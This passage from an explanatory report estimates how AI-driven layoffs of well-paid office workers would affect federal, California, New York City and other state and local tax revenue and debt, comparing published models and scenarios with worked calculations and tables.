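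The 2027 budget also cuts the line that funds the Employment Service, the public agency that helps people find jobs, from $880 million to $400 million. That line also pays for some labor statistics, veterans' programs and the processing of foreign workers' applications, so the cut to the Employment Service alone may be larger or smaller. Evermore wants to rebuild the service so that newly laid-off workers can get advice from someone who knows which local employers are hiring. Shorter job searches would also save the trust funds money. If 100,000 California claimants receiving the maximum benefit each spent one week less on benefits, the state's fund would save $45 million, more than twice what it held in January.

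## What federal revenue loses when well-paid jobs go

If a million people like the California analyst, single and earning $200,000, lost their jobs and stayed out of work for a year, the federal government would lose about $65 billion in income and payroll tax. For a million workers earning $50,000, the loss would be about $11.5 billion. By comparison, the states together collect about $47 billion a year to pay for unemployment benefits.

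Federal revenue was roughly $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, so losing a million analyst jobs would reduce it by a little over 1 percent. The loss could be larger, depending on how many such jobs disappear, how soon, and who receives the money that used to pay the salaries.

### Who pays the tax now

A fairly small group pays most of the federal income tax. In tax year 2022, according to IRS statistics, the top 1 percent of returns paid about 40 percent of it, the top 5 percent about 61 percent, and the top 10 percent about 72 percent. The top 10 percent started at about $179,000 of income and the top 1 percent at about $663,000. The top 10 percent received just under half of all reported income.

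Most well-paid office workers file returns in the top tenth but below the top 1 percent. This group paid about 32 percent of the income tax, and most of its income is wages. Many are two-salary couples, who drop out of the group if one of them loses a job. On returns above $10 million, wages make up less than a fifth of income. A wave of layoffs wouldn't directly affect the rest, which is mostly business profit, dividends and gains on shares.

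Payroll taxes depend much less on high earners, because Social Security tax applies only up to a wage ceiling. A worker on $50,000 and her employer together pay 15.3 percent of her wages. The combined rate is 14.3 percent for the analyst and 5.9 percent for someone on $1 million, even with the extra 0.9 percent that high earners pay toward Medicare. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) average rate for income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes combined was 20.6 percent for all households in 2022 and 25.9 percent for the top fifth.

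Researchers disagree about how much federal revenue comes from work. Price and Suresh, in their RAND study, report that individual income and payroll taxes, which they describe as taxes on labor income, supplied 84 percent of it in 2024. That overstates the share from work because the individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains, rent and the profits of many private businesses. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate about three-quarters by attributing only a fifth of the individual income tax to business and investment income. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), a RAND brief by Wenger, Carter Price and Monique Martineau, puts the share at two-thirds.

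Two-thirds is probably the best estimate of the share of individual income tax that comes from work. A higher share would fit less well with the top 1 percent paying 40 percent of the tax and getting more than half of their income from sources other than wages. Korinek and Lockwood also count tax on retirement income as tax on labor, but retirees will keep paying that tax after AI takes over their old jobs.

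### What comes back after a $200,000 job disappears

The analyst's employer pays half of her payroll taxes, or $14,339, on top of her $200,000 salary, so her job costs $214,339 a year, excluding health insurance and other benefits. The Treasury receives $65,412 of that, or 30.5 percent. When the job goes, the Treasury's loss depends on what happens to the $214,339 the employer no longer spends on her.

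Suppose the software that replaces her costs almost nothing and the employer keeps the whole sum as profit. Corporate tax at 21 percent brings in $45,011 that year. If the firm paid out the rest as dividends to wealthy people with ordinary brokerage accounts, they would owe another 23.8 percent, bringing the total to $85,311, more than the Treasury got from her job. But Tax Policy Center researchers have estimated that taxable accounts hold only about a quarter of U.S. corporate stock. Retirement accounts, pension funds, charities and foreigners hold most of the rest and pay little or none of this tax when the dividends are paid.

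If the firm reinvests the profit instead, its shares rise in value, and shareholders owe tax only when they sell. Dynan and colleagues estimate the effective rate on such gains at 9 percent, after allowing for the delay and for gains that escape income tax when the owner dies. That adds $15,240 to the corporate tax, for a total of $60,251, or 92 percent of the tax revenue from the job. On these assumptions the Treasury loses little, though it receives about a quarter of the money years late.

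Firms rarely pay the full 21 percent on extra profit, though. A firm that spends its savings on servers can deduct the entire cost immediately, which may eliminate that year's corporate tax on those savings. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* makes the same point about AI in general, that deductions and write-offs push the effective rate below the official one.

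Dynan and colleagues try to capture this with a single tax rate on the capital income that AI generates. The calculation has four steps:

1. The CBO expects new equipment to face a tax rate of about 6 percent and new buildings about 21 percent, when the investment earns just enough to cover its cost of capital. They use 10 percent as a rough average.
2. Profits above that level, and income from assets that already exist, face the 21 percent corporate tax and then the 9 percent rate on gains, which together come to 28 percent.
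3. They assume that half of AI's capital income is of each kind, which gives 19 percent.
4. They lower that to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

At 15 percent, the analyst's $214,339 yields $32,151, about half of what her job did.

The employer might instead pay all of it to an AI company. If the vendor keeps a fifth as profit, its corporate tax is $9,002. The rest pays for chips, electricity and engineers. The Treasury also collects some tax from the people and companies the vendor pays, unless they are abroad. A vendor that spends more than it earns owes no corporate tax. Korinek and Lockwood describe a similar but more distant case, in which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little profit to tax.

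Other countries can lose more revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the United States, where the AI vendor's profit stays in the country, with Britain, where it leaves as a licence fee to a foreign owner.

Competition could also force the employer to pass the saving on to its customers, who owe no income tax on lower prices. If they spend the saving on something else, it becomes other people's wages and profits, and the Treasury collects $44,154 at the average federal rate of 20.6 percent, but it collects nothing from the saving if total spending falls instead.

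| What happens to the $214,339 | Federal tax it yields | Share of the lost $65,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer keeps it as profit, corporate tax only | $45,011 | 69% |
| The same, plus later tax on shareholders' gains | $60,251 | 92% |
| Employer's profit, at the 15 percent rate | $32,151 | 49% |
| AI vendor with a 20 percent profit margin, before tax on its suppliers | $9,002 | 14% |
| Lower prices, and customers spend the saving | $44,154 | 68% |
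| Lower prices, and total spending falls | $0 | 0% |

A mix of the rows is more likely than any one alone. If 30 percent went to the vendor, 40 percent stayed with the employer as fully taxed profit, and 30 percent went to customers who spent it, the Treasury would recover about $34,000 in the first year, or 52 percent.

How much the Treasury recovers also depends on the analyst's next job. If she finds work at $120,000, she and her new employer pay $35,930 in income and payroll tax, which together with the $34,000 is slightly more than the Treasury collected before the layoff. If that job pays $50,000, they pay $11,470, and the Treasury recovers 69 percent of what it lost. If she never works again, the Treasury recovers only the 52 percent and may also have to help support her.

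### A model in which revenue falls

Price and Suresh built four scenarios by varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They applied them to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor, and to a transition in which it replaces 10 percent of the workforce. According to Wenger, they used a RAND budget model to estimate income taxes, payroll taxes and corporate receipts under each set of assumptions.

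Price and Suresh conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. If a few companies control AI and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become business profit, but the corporate tax on that profit doesn't replace the lost tax revenue from wages. They estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

The lost-salary example gives a rough check on that. The Treasury takes 30.5 percent of what the analyst costs her employer, so a 21 percent corporate rate would have to rise by about half to match it. For someone earning $1 million, the Treasury takes 37 percent, and the rate would have to rise by three-quarters. Deductions lower the rate firms actually pay below 21 percent, so doubling the corporate rate is a reasonable estimate for well-paid workers. But comparing corporate and labor rates leaves out the tax shareholders pay later, which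 in the analyst's case closes most of the gap.

If AI is cheap and everyone can use it, the result is worse for the Treasury. Firms that sell legal research or bookkeeping would have to compete with software priced at little more than it costs to run. Prices would fall, many firms would lose their profits or close, and corporate tax receipts would drop. Price and Suresh warn that GDP measured in dollars could shrink even if the country produced as much as before.

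Falling prices are the best case for consumers but the most damaging one for public finances, because they also make existing debt harder to carry. Federal debt is about the size of a year's GDP, and most of it is fixed in dollars. If GDP in dollars fell by 10 percent, debt would rise from 100 to 111 percent of GDP even without new borrowing.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts part of this into a formula. Suppose that some of the economy's capital income now appears as AI profits, above the normal return on investment. With tax rates fixed, the strain on the budget changes by

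−(τ_Π − τ_K) × s_Π

Here τ_Π is the tax rate on AI profits, τ_K is the rate on normal capital income, and s_Π is the share of national income that goes to AI profits. The strain falls when the government taxes AI profits more heavily than normal returns, and rises when it taxes them less. Monopoly pricing is bad for customers, but it produces profits that the government can tax. With the 28 percent and 10 percent rates from the calculation above, AI profits worth 5 percent of national income would bring in about 0.9 percent of national income more in tax than the same amount of normal returns would.

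The mildest of the RAND findings concerns workers who do find new jobs at similar pay. Price and Suresh compare even that shock to a recession. The comparison holds up if the displaced workers are well paid. Suppose that 10 percent of workers lose their jobs for six months. If they earn twice the average, the lost tax comes to about 1.7 percent of GDP that year, before any tax on the profits that replace their wages. If they earn average pay, it is about 0.7 percent. After the financial crisis, the automatic stabilizers lowered revenue by 1.2 percent of potential GDP. (These estimates assume that wages and benefits make up about 60 percent of GDP, that average pay is $70,000 and that everyone is single, which overstates the tax that married people pay.)

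Losing the same jobs permanently would be far more serious. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of Americans' work hours over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest.

### A model in which debt falls

Dynan and colleagues asked instead how AI would affect federal debt over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They started from the CBO's long-term projections, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Then they added faster growth in total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The CBO expects this productivity to grow by 1.1 percent a year in most of the private sector.

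| Scenario | Added productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the added income | Debt in 2056, compared with the CBO's 175% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points lower |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth | 49 points lower |
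| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Even the best of these scenarios leaves debt higher than it is today. Debt is about 135 percent of GDP in the first scenario and about 125 percent in the others, according to an interview with Harvard GSAS about the research.

Very little of this improvement comes from taxes. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 to federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Another 7 come from the effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Only 2 come from revenue rising faster than GDP. Faster growth moves people into higher tax brackets, but after three decades this adds just 0.14 percent of GDP to annual revenue.

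The spending effect comes largely from how the law and the projections work. Once people retire, their Social Security benefits rise with prices, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow faster. In the projections, spending that Congress votes each year, including defense, falls from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let all this happen. Federal revenue and most categories of spending outside the largest benefit programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, so they warn that the improvement may be at least partly illusory.

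In the CBO's analysis, interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they didn't rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower.

The second scenario rises from 39 to 49 points because the gains go to people who face higher tax rates. Dynan and colleagues tax the extra income at 25.9 percent, the average for the top fifth, instead of 20.6 percent, the average for everyone. Payroll taxes bring in less because more of the extra pay is above the Social Security ceiling, but higher income tax revenue more than offsets this.

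The last scenario is closest to what the pessimists fear. GDP ends up about 35 percent higher than it would be without AI's extra growth, compared with 16 percent in the other scenarios. But debt falls by no more than in the second and third, because all the additional income goes to owners of capital and is taxed at 15 percent. If the income went to both labor and capital and was taxed at 25.9 percent, Dynan and colleagues calculate that debt would fall by 94 points of GDP, to below today's level. The lower tax rate on capital therefore leaves debt 45 points higher after 30 years.

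The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital may be wider than the difference between those two rates. The 25.9 percent is an average across all the income of the top fifth, including dividends and capital gains. The rate on the analyst's salary alone is 30.5 percent.

### Why the two results differ

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things and start from different assumptions.

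| | RAND simulations | Thirty-year debt scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Tax receipts | Debt relative to GDP, including spending |
| Work displaced | 10 percent of the workforce, or all of it | None to 6 percent of workers |
| Pace | A transition, set beside a hypothetical end state | Gradual, over ten or thirty years |
| Output | Falls when households lose their pay | Rises; extra labor or capital replaces lost work |
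| Prices | May fall if AI sells at cost | No AI-driven fall in prices |
| Displaced workers' pay | High, so their lost tax is large | No adjustment |

The last row matters more for white-collar displacement than for most other kinds. In the "capital wins" scenario, capital replaces 6 percent of workers, so the income they would have earned goes to capital owners and is taxed at a different rate. Dynan and colleagues chose not to adjust for this. They explain in a footnote that the effect might be small, because if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid, their average income tax rate might be close to or below the rate on capital.

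That is a fair assumption for call-center workers but a poor one for lawyers and programmers. A rough calculation of how much this matters uses the same simplifications as before, applies a 15 percent tax rate to the replaced wages, and assumes that the revenue loss grows steadily over the 30 years and accrues no interest.

| Average pay of displaced workers | Tax as a share of what they cost their employer | Revenue lost in year 30 | Added debt by then |
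|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 20% | 0.1% of GDP | About 1 point |
| $70,000 | 23% | 0.3% of GDP | About 4 points |
| $140,000 | 29% | 1.0% of GDP | About 15 points |

The omission would hardly matter if the displaced workers earned half the average wage, but correcting it would remove almost a third of the 49-point improvement if they earned twice the average. Dynan and colleagues also leave out government spending on the people who lose their jobs. They note that many of those people would lose health insurance too, which would put pressure on Congress to extend public coverage.

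Even in the worst row of the table, debt stays well below the CBO's projection because the economy is so much bigger. The result depends most on the growth assumption.

A third model supports this. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, simulated what a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would do to the budget over ten years. In the simplest version, the annual deficit falls from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. They then added five effects that AI in particular might have:

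- People live longer, so more of them collect Social Security and Medicare.
- Income moves from labor to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Fewer people work, and more of them need income support.
- Interest rates rise, which makes the debt more expensive.
- An arms race in AI pushes up defense spending.

Together these could offset more than half of the improvement. Even so, Harris and colleagues found that GDP growth affected deficits far more than any other variable they tested.

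The case for optimism is strongest when growth is extreme. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled the economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and 0.1 points to the unemployment rate. In their extreme scenario, AI takes over nearly half of the cognitive work people do today, and the economy is growing 15 percent a year by 2030.

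Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that total labor income in that extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher, but labor's share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, so the extra output goes to capital. If labor income is taxed at 25.9 percent and capital income at 15 percent, federal revenue would be about 22 percent higher than without AI, though it would fall as a share of GDP.

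That calculation treats all wages alike, but the Treasury collects less when the same total pay moves from professionals to lower-paid workers. Four $50,000 salaries bring in 30 percent less federal tax than one of $200,000. But the economy grows so much in the extreme scenario that revenue would still be about 1 percent higher than without AI, even if the tax on every dollar of pay fell by 30 percent.

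The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, uses a similar argument to reject the worry entirely (ITIF 2026). It calculated that labor's share of income would have to fall sharply in a single year before tax revenue dropped. In the same kind of calculation with the 25.9 and 15 percent rates, labor's share could fall from 57 to about 49.5 percent in a year before revenue declined, assuming GDP in dollars grew by 4 percent.

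The arithmetic is right, but a government whose revenue stays flat in dollars is still in difficulty because its costs keep rising. Social Security and Medicare cost more each year as the population ages, and interest on the debt rises too. In that example, revenue would also have fallen by about 4 percent relative to the economy.

Reason estimated that even in a favorable scenario, AI would add only about $1 trillion a year in net revenue by 2036, and less if most of the gains went to owners of capital. The $1 trillion is a little over half of the $1.9 trillion deficit that the CBO projected for fiscal 2026.

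### When the growth arrives

Economic growth would do the most to offset the revenue lost with well-paid jobs, but it may not come soon enough. Suppose again that AI permanently replaces 10 percent of workers, who earn twice the average. Their pay amounts to about 12 percent of GDP. If all of that pay becomes capital income, the tax rate on it falls from 29 to 15 percent, and the Treasury loses about 1.7 percent of GDP a year, or roughly a tenth of federal revenue.

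If the additional output also goes to capital, GDP has to be about 11 percent higher than it would otherwise have been to bring in that much tax. In the fastest of the four growth scenarios in Dynan and colleagues, GDP is only 9 percent higher after a decade. If the displacement also took ten years or more, the extra growth would roughly keep pace with it, and federal revenue might barely fall. If it took two years, revenue would fall long before growth could make up the loss, and the gap would be about $500 billion a year at today's GDP.

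The loss would be worse if all the savings went to customers through lower prices and total spending didn't recover. The Treasury would then lose the full 29 percent, and the economy would have to grow by about 23 percent to make up the loss, more than twice as much.

If all the displaced workers, who had been earning $140,000, soon found work at $70,000, each new job would bring in $17,280 a year in income and payroll tax. Together with the tax on the profits from their old work, that would replace about nine-tenths of the $43,754 the Treasury used to collect from each of them, leaving about a tenth for extra growth to cover.

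The thirty-year scenarios are therefore of little use for judging the first few years of a fast shock. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that pace would be crucial, but they assume moderate job losses that coincide with productivity gains. AI could instead replace workers before it makes the economy much richer, for example if firms adopted it mainly to cut payroll while new products and industries took longer to appear.

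Unlike most states that tax the same salaries, the federal government could borrow to get through those years, but this would add to its debt and might raise interest rates.

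## How exposed state and city budgets are

A white-collar shock would also cut revenue in states with an income tax, and those states have much less time than the federal government to wait for growth to replace the money. California collects about $14,400 a year from the analyst earning $200,000 and about $1,000 from a worker earning $50,000. If the analyst spends a year out of work, the state loses the whole $14,400, because it doesn't tax unemployment benefits.

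The loss depends heavily on where she lives. The table is again for a single filer with no other income who takes the standard deduction.

| Where the analyst lives | State and city income tax lost in a year |
|---|---|
| New York City | about $18,600, including $7,300 of city tax |
| California | about $14,400 |
| Illinois | about $9,800 |
| Texas or Washington State | $0 |

If 100,000 Californians like her lost their jobs for a year, the state would lose about $1.4 billion, or 1 percent of its income tax revenue. It could absorb that, but a loss several times larger would be harder to manage because California's constitution requires a balanced budget for the coming year.

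### Why California's revenue follows the stock market

The richest 1 percent of Californians pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). The state receives about 18 million returns, so that share comes from roughly 180,000 households, and a typical analyst earns far too little to be in one of them. Income tax supplies about two-thirds of the General Fund, the state's main operating account.

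According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Revenue Volatility and California's Reserve Policy* (2026), this makes revenue unstable because the incomes of the rich react more strongly to the economy and asset prices than other incomes do, and because progressive tax rates concentrate the tax on those incomes. Four episodes show that revenue does not always move closely with employment.

| Episode | Jobs | Income tax |
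|---|---|---|
| Dot-com bust | Mild national recession, heavy losses in tech | Fell from about $45 billion in 2000–01 to $33 billion a year later |
| Financial crisis | Deep recession | Fell from about $54 billion in 2007–08 to $43 billion a year later |
| Pandemic | Nearly 3 million Californians lost jobs within weeks | Rose |
| 2022 market fall | Largely flat | Fell 25 percent in a year |

The first two falls were 26 and 20 percent. The *California Economy & Taxes Blog* from the Legislative Analyst's Office reports that after major market downturns the drop was 30 percent and lasted three years, while smaller, shorter downturns did little lasting damage. The 30 percent figure is probably higher because it also counts the growth the state lost.

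The pandemic is the most useful comparison for a white-collar shock because it was nearly the opposite. In the spring of 2020, the California governor's office expected a $54 billion budget problem. By November, the state's three largest taxes were bringing in 22 percent more than the budget assumed, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026). Unemployment had peaked at 16 percent, but job losses fell mainly on people earning less than $20 an hour. Employment among people earning more than $60 an hour (about $125,000 a year) had already returned to its pre-pandemic level, and share prices were rising.

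The tax system withstood the pandemic, one of the worst job shocks on record, because the people who lost their jobs paid relatively little tax. AI could instead displace workers earning $60 an hour, who pay more. The pandemic is the largest recent test of state revenue, but it gives no reason to expect that revenue would hold up in that case.

California's income tax collections fell when technology shares dropped in 2022, without a recession or mass layoffs. Over two fiscal years, they came in $65 billion below what the 2022 budget had assumed. CalChamber Alert's *State Budget Deficits Tagged at $68 Billion* (2023) quotes state analysts comparing the drop with those of the dot-com bust and the Great Recession.

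### The AI windfall

California's revenue has since recovered, largely because of AI. CalTax (2026) reported that in May 2026 the state's analysts forecast $25 billion more from the three largest taxes over three fiscal years than the governor's January budget had. They attributed almost all of the increase to enthusiasm about AI and the accompanying stock boom.

States collect some of the income tax on stock pay through paycheck withholding. Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in installments. Each installment counts as ordinary pay at that day's share price, so the employer has to withhold tax on it. If an engineer receives 1,000 shares when the price is $200, her taxable pay rises by $200,000, and at California's usual 10.23 percent withholding rate for stock pay, the state gets $20,460. If the price halves before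 her next 1,000 shares arrive, the state gets $10,230, even though she has the same job.

Stock pay at ten large technology companies accounts for about 13 percent of California's income tax withholding, or roughly $14 billion a year, the LAO estimated on December 2, 2026. That is up from about 10 percent a year earlier and a little over 6 percent three years before that. These companies supplied nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. The total will probably rise because it doesn't yet include Anthropic, which recently went public.

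The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates these figures from company financial reports and assumptions about how many of each company's employees live in California. The estimates may understate the link to the stock market. In the fall of 2025, withholding on everything other than this stock pay was growing by about 8 percent a year, while employment was flat and total pay was up only about 2 percent. The analysts suspected that the stock market explained much of the difference in ways their data didn't capture.

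California's revenue boomed while its job market stalled, and the state ended 2025 with fewer payroll jobs than a year earlier. CalMatters reported that jobs in the Bay Area's information industry fell 1.3 percent between September 2024 and August 2025. Jeff Bellisario of the Bay Area Council Economic Institute said past tech booms had brought employment booms. Hiring has since picked up, but the 148,700 jobs added in 2026 by October are a modest gain for a state with roughly 18 million jobs.

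For a while, AI layoffs at these companies could raise state revenue. If a company dismissed a tenth of its staff and its shares rose 20 percent in response, withholding on its stock pay would rise by about 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). A state can therefore collect more tax from AI than it loses, but California gets this windfall because the companies' employees live there. Illinois taxes the incomes of lawyers, accountants and insurance analysts, whose work is just as exposed, but it has no comparable group of AI companies. It would lose tax on salaries without collecting more tax on stock pay to offset the loss.

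### Where California's budget stands in late 2026

Even with the windfall, California spends more than it collects. General Fund spending rose from $146 billion in 2019–20 to $248 billion in the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition*. Much of the growth dates from 2021 and 2022, when record surpluses paid for new programs whose costs continued after the surpluses ended.

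In June, California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a budget that he said would balance for two years. On November 18, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) projected a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28 and gaps of about $15 billion a year from 2028–29. It was the fifth year in a row that the office had forecast a shortfall. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that, in the Legislative Analyst's view, closing the larger gap would require the state to reverse essentially every service expansion since 2019–20, including health coverage for undocumented adults, or find a new tax bigger than the current 10 to 12 percent rates on top earners, which voters had just made permanent.

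These projections already assume the boom fades. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office expected income tax revenue to fall from $152.4 billion in 2025–26 to $141.1 billion in 2027–28. The November forecast is again lower than recent collections would suggest, in case the market falls.

An actual stock market crash would be much worse. California's Legislative Analyst's Office modeled a market that peaks at the end of 2026 and falls throughout 2027, which would produce annual deficits of more than $30 billion, reaching about $35 billion in 2028–29. The office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) estimated that a repeat of the dot-com bust could reduce revenue by as much as $100 billion. General reserves under the governor's May plan would be just under $20 billion by June 2027.

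The analysts think AI shares are probably a bubble, but Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Wedbush Securities, told CalMatters that the boom was in the third year of a buildout lasting eight to ten years. California's budget would be at risk even if Ives were right about the technology. The internet transformed the economy, but the state's income tax revenue still fell by a quarter when internet shares crashed.

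A market fall is also a bigger threat to California's budget than all but very large layoffs. In May the state's finance department estimated that a sustained fall of more than 20 percent would put revenue $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast, even without a recession (Sisney, *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*). Layoffs alone would reduce income tax by that much only if between 1 million and 1.4 million people earning $200,000 were out of work for a year.

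### New York City's five scenarios

New York City has the most detailed official estimate of what AI could do to a local budget. Comptroller Mark Levine, the city's chief financial officer, and his staff produced it for *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026). They started with four national scenarios from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics and added a fifth, "AI Shockwave", in which AI replaces office workers faster than other employers can hire them. They then ran all five through the city's own models of jobs, wages, Wall Street profits and taxes.

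The probabilities are judgments. Moody's gave its baseline a 40 percent probability, and the Comptroller's office moved five percentage points of that to the Shockwave scenario because AI spending and the use of computing power had grown quickly in early 2026.

| Scenario | Probability | Private jobs in the worst year | Largest yearly revenue gap | Revenue through fiscal 2030, compared with baseline |
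|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (baseline) | 35% | 42,000 gained | – | – |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 52,500 lost | $4.2 billion | $9 billion lower |
| Job Replacement | 20% | 13,600 lost | $2.2 billion | $5.5 billion lower |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 33,500 gained | none | $8 billion higher |
| AI Shockwave | 5% | 111,000 lost | $5.0 billion | $14 billion lower |

In AI Falls Flat, investors decide that companies have overspent on data centers, share prices drop by nearly 35 percent, and a brief recession follows. The city loses 52,500 private jobs in a year, only 5,000 of them in office industries, yet tax revenue falls by $3.4 billion the next fiscal year. The revenue loss is large relative to the office job loss in large part because Wall Street profits are $18.5 billion below the baseline.

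In the Shockwave scenario, the city loses about 111,000 private jobs in 2027, nearly three in five of them in office industries such as finance, law and information. By early 2029 it has 259,000 fewer private jobs than in the baseline. Total wages end up about 7 percent lower.

Income tax on the lost office jobs accounts for only a small part of the missing revenue. By the end of 2028, the Shockwave scenario leaves the city with about 140,000 fewer office jobs than the baseline. If everyone in those jobs had earned $200,000 and lived in the city, the lost city income tax would be about $1 billion a year, a fifth of the $5 billion gap in fiscal 2029. The share may be smaller, because the city doesn't tax the wages of people who commute from outside. The rest comes from slower pay growth among people who keep their jobs, weaker spending, fewer property deals and lower profits. The scenario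 also includes a fall in Wall Street share values, so part of the revenue loss comes from the market decline.

In the Job Replacement scenario, AI also causes the job losses, and the city ends 2030 with 96,000 fewer private jobs than in the baseline. But Wall Street's profits stay above the baseline throughout, so business taxes hold up and the total loss of tax revenue is $5.5 billion. A city that taxes the firms doing the automating can recover part of the tax revenue it loses on wages.

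### Which threat is larger

A market fall looks like the more likely danger to the same tax base. The Comptroller's office considers an AI bust five times as likely as the Shockwave scenario. Multiplying each scenario's loss by its probability gives an expected loss of about $2.2 billion for the bust and $0.7 billion for the Shockwave.

That comparison understates the expected loss from displacement because it leaves out Job Replacement, the other scenario in which AI takes jobs. Including it adds $1.1 billion, bringing the total for the two displacement scenarios to $1.8 billion, not far below the bust. If the Shockwave had a 10 percent chance instead of 5, displacement would be the larger expected loss.

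The budget gaps also differ in timing. The bust opens a $4.2 billion gap in fiscal 2027, which shrinks to $0.6 billion by 2030. In the Shockwave, the gap is only $1.1 billion in 2027, but it grows to $5 billion in 2029 and is still $4.5 billion in 2030. A city can use reserves to wait out the bust, but the Shockwave looks more like a lasting loss of income, so reserves would only postpone the cuts.

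The scenarios are a little out of date, because the Comptroller's office wrote them before the war in Iran and the later rise in share prices. In the Shockwave, job losses accelerate toward the end of 2026, and so far the record-low national claims of early November don't fit that path. The Shockwave is also much milder than the Citrini memo's scenario. National job losses reach 5.4 million, and labor's share of income falls by 1.5 percentage points, compared with ten in the memo. If something like the memo's scenario happened, the city would lose far more than $14 billion.

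New York City would enter any of these scenarios with low savings. Its rainy day fund held about $2 billion in May, and a trust for retired workers' health care, which the city has used as a reserve before, held another $5.2 billion. The Comptroller's office wants $13.5 billion, or 16 percent of tax revenue, because past downturns have cost the city about that share of a year's revenue before it recovered.

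The $7.2 billion would cover about four-fifths of the losses in the bust. In the Shockwave it would cover half and run out around the end of 2028, roughly when the yearly gap would be largest. The city might also want to spend more at that point, for example to top up unemployment benefits. S&P, the credit rating agency, ranked the city's 2025 reserves second-lowest relative to budget among the ten largest U.S. cities, ahead of only Chicago.

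### Places that don't tax wages

Texas and Washington State don't collect income tax on wages in 2026, so they lose nothing directly when the analyst loses her salary, but they lose some sales tax when she spends less. Suppose she spent $40,000 a year on taxable purchases and cuts that by 30 percent. At Texas's state rate of 6.25 percent, the state loses $750 a year, about a twentieth of California's income tax loss. Sales tax doesn't apply to much of what high earners spend money on, such as housing, or to anything they save.

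Washington also taxes businesses on their gross receipts, without deducting payroll. A law firm that replaces half its associates with software and keeps the same clients owes the same tax as before. The tax is therefore unusually resistant to automation, though the amount owed falls if competition pushes down the firm's prices. Washington taxes large capital gains, which exposes its budget somewhat to the stock market, but much less than California's.

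A white-collar shock would still hurt these states. Laid-off professionals who move away stop paying any tax there, and a downturn that spreads to shops and restaurants reduces the sales tax collected from everyone. These states also gain less from AI workers' pay. Texas, for example, collects no income tax on an engineer's $200,000 in vested shares. But they are much less exposed in the first year or two. Texas can also draw on more than $20 billion in its rainy day fund, though its unemployment trust fund is nearly empty.

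### Office buildings and property tax

Cities and school districts rely heavily on property tax, which reacts slowly. Assessors value an office building largely by its rental income, using a simple ratio:

value = yearly net rent / return that investors require

An office building with $10 million in net rent is worth about $167 million if investors require a 6 percent return. If rents fall by 20 percent and nervous investors require 7 percent, its value drops 31 percent, to about $114 million. A moderate fall in demand for offices can therefore cause a much larger fall in the tax base.

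Weaker demand for offices would take years to reduce a city's property tax revenue. Office tenants often sign leases of about ten years, and New York City phases in changes to the assessed value of commercial buildings over five years. Revenue from taxes on property sales would fall much sooner, because fewer buildings sell as soon as buyers and sellers disagree about prices.

The $14 billion Shockwave estimate doesn't include lost property tax revenue. The Comptroller's office modeled only the taxes that respond most to the economy, which are those on income, business, sales and property deals. These bring in $43.6 billion of the city's $84.4 billion in tax revenue, and property tax makes up most of the rest. Office buildings pay about a fifth of New York's property tax, or very roughly $7 billion a year. If their values fell by 31 percent and the city didn't change its tax rates, it would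 eventually lose about $2 billion a year on top of the Shockwave losses.

Many local governments would avoid that loss because they set the total amount of property tax first and then divide it among owners. When office values fall, homeowners and shops pay more, and some of those homeowners may have lost their jobs in the layoffs that emptied the offices.

For now, the office market is moving the other way. Manhattan firms leased nearly 31 million square feet of offices in 2025, 32 percent more than the year before, and leasing sped up again in early 2026. Tenants signing long leases evidently expect to need the space. Even if they are wrong, the owners will collect rent for years.

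### How far state savings would go

States as a group are better prepared than they were before earlier recessions. According to surveys by the National Association of State Budget Officers, the median state's rainy day fund held about 13 percent of a year's general spending in the mid-2020s, compared with about 8 percent before the pandemic and about 2 percent after the financial crisis. Together the funds held more than $150 billion. Illinois combines exposed salaries with a rainy day fund of only about 4 percent of general spending and an unemployment trust fund well below the recommended minimum.

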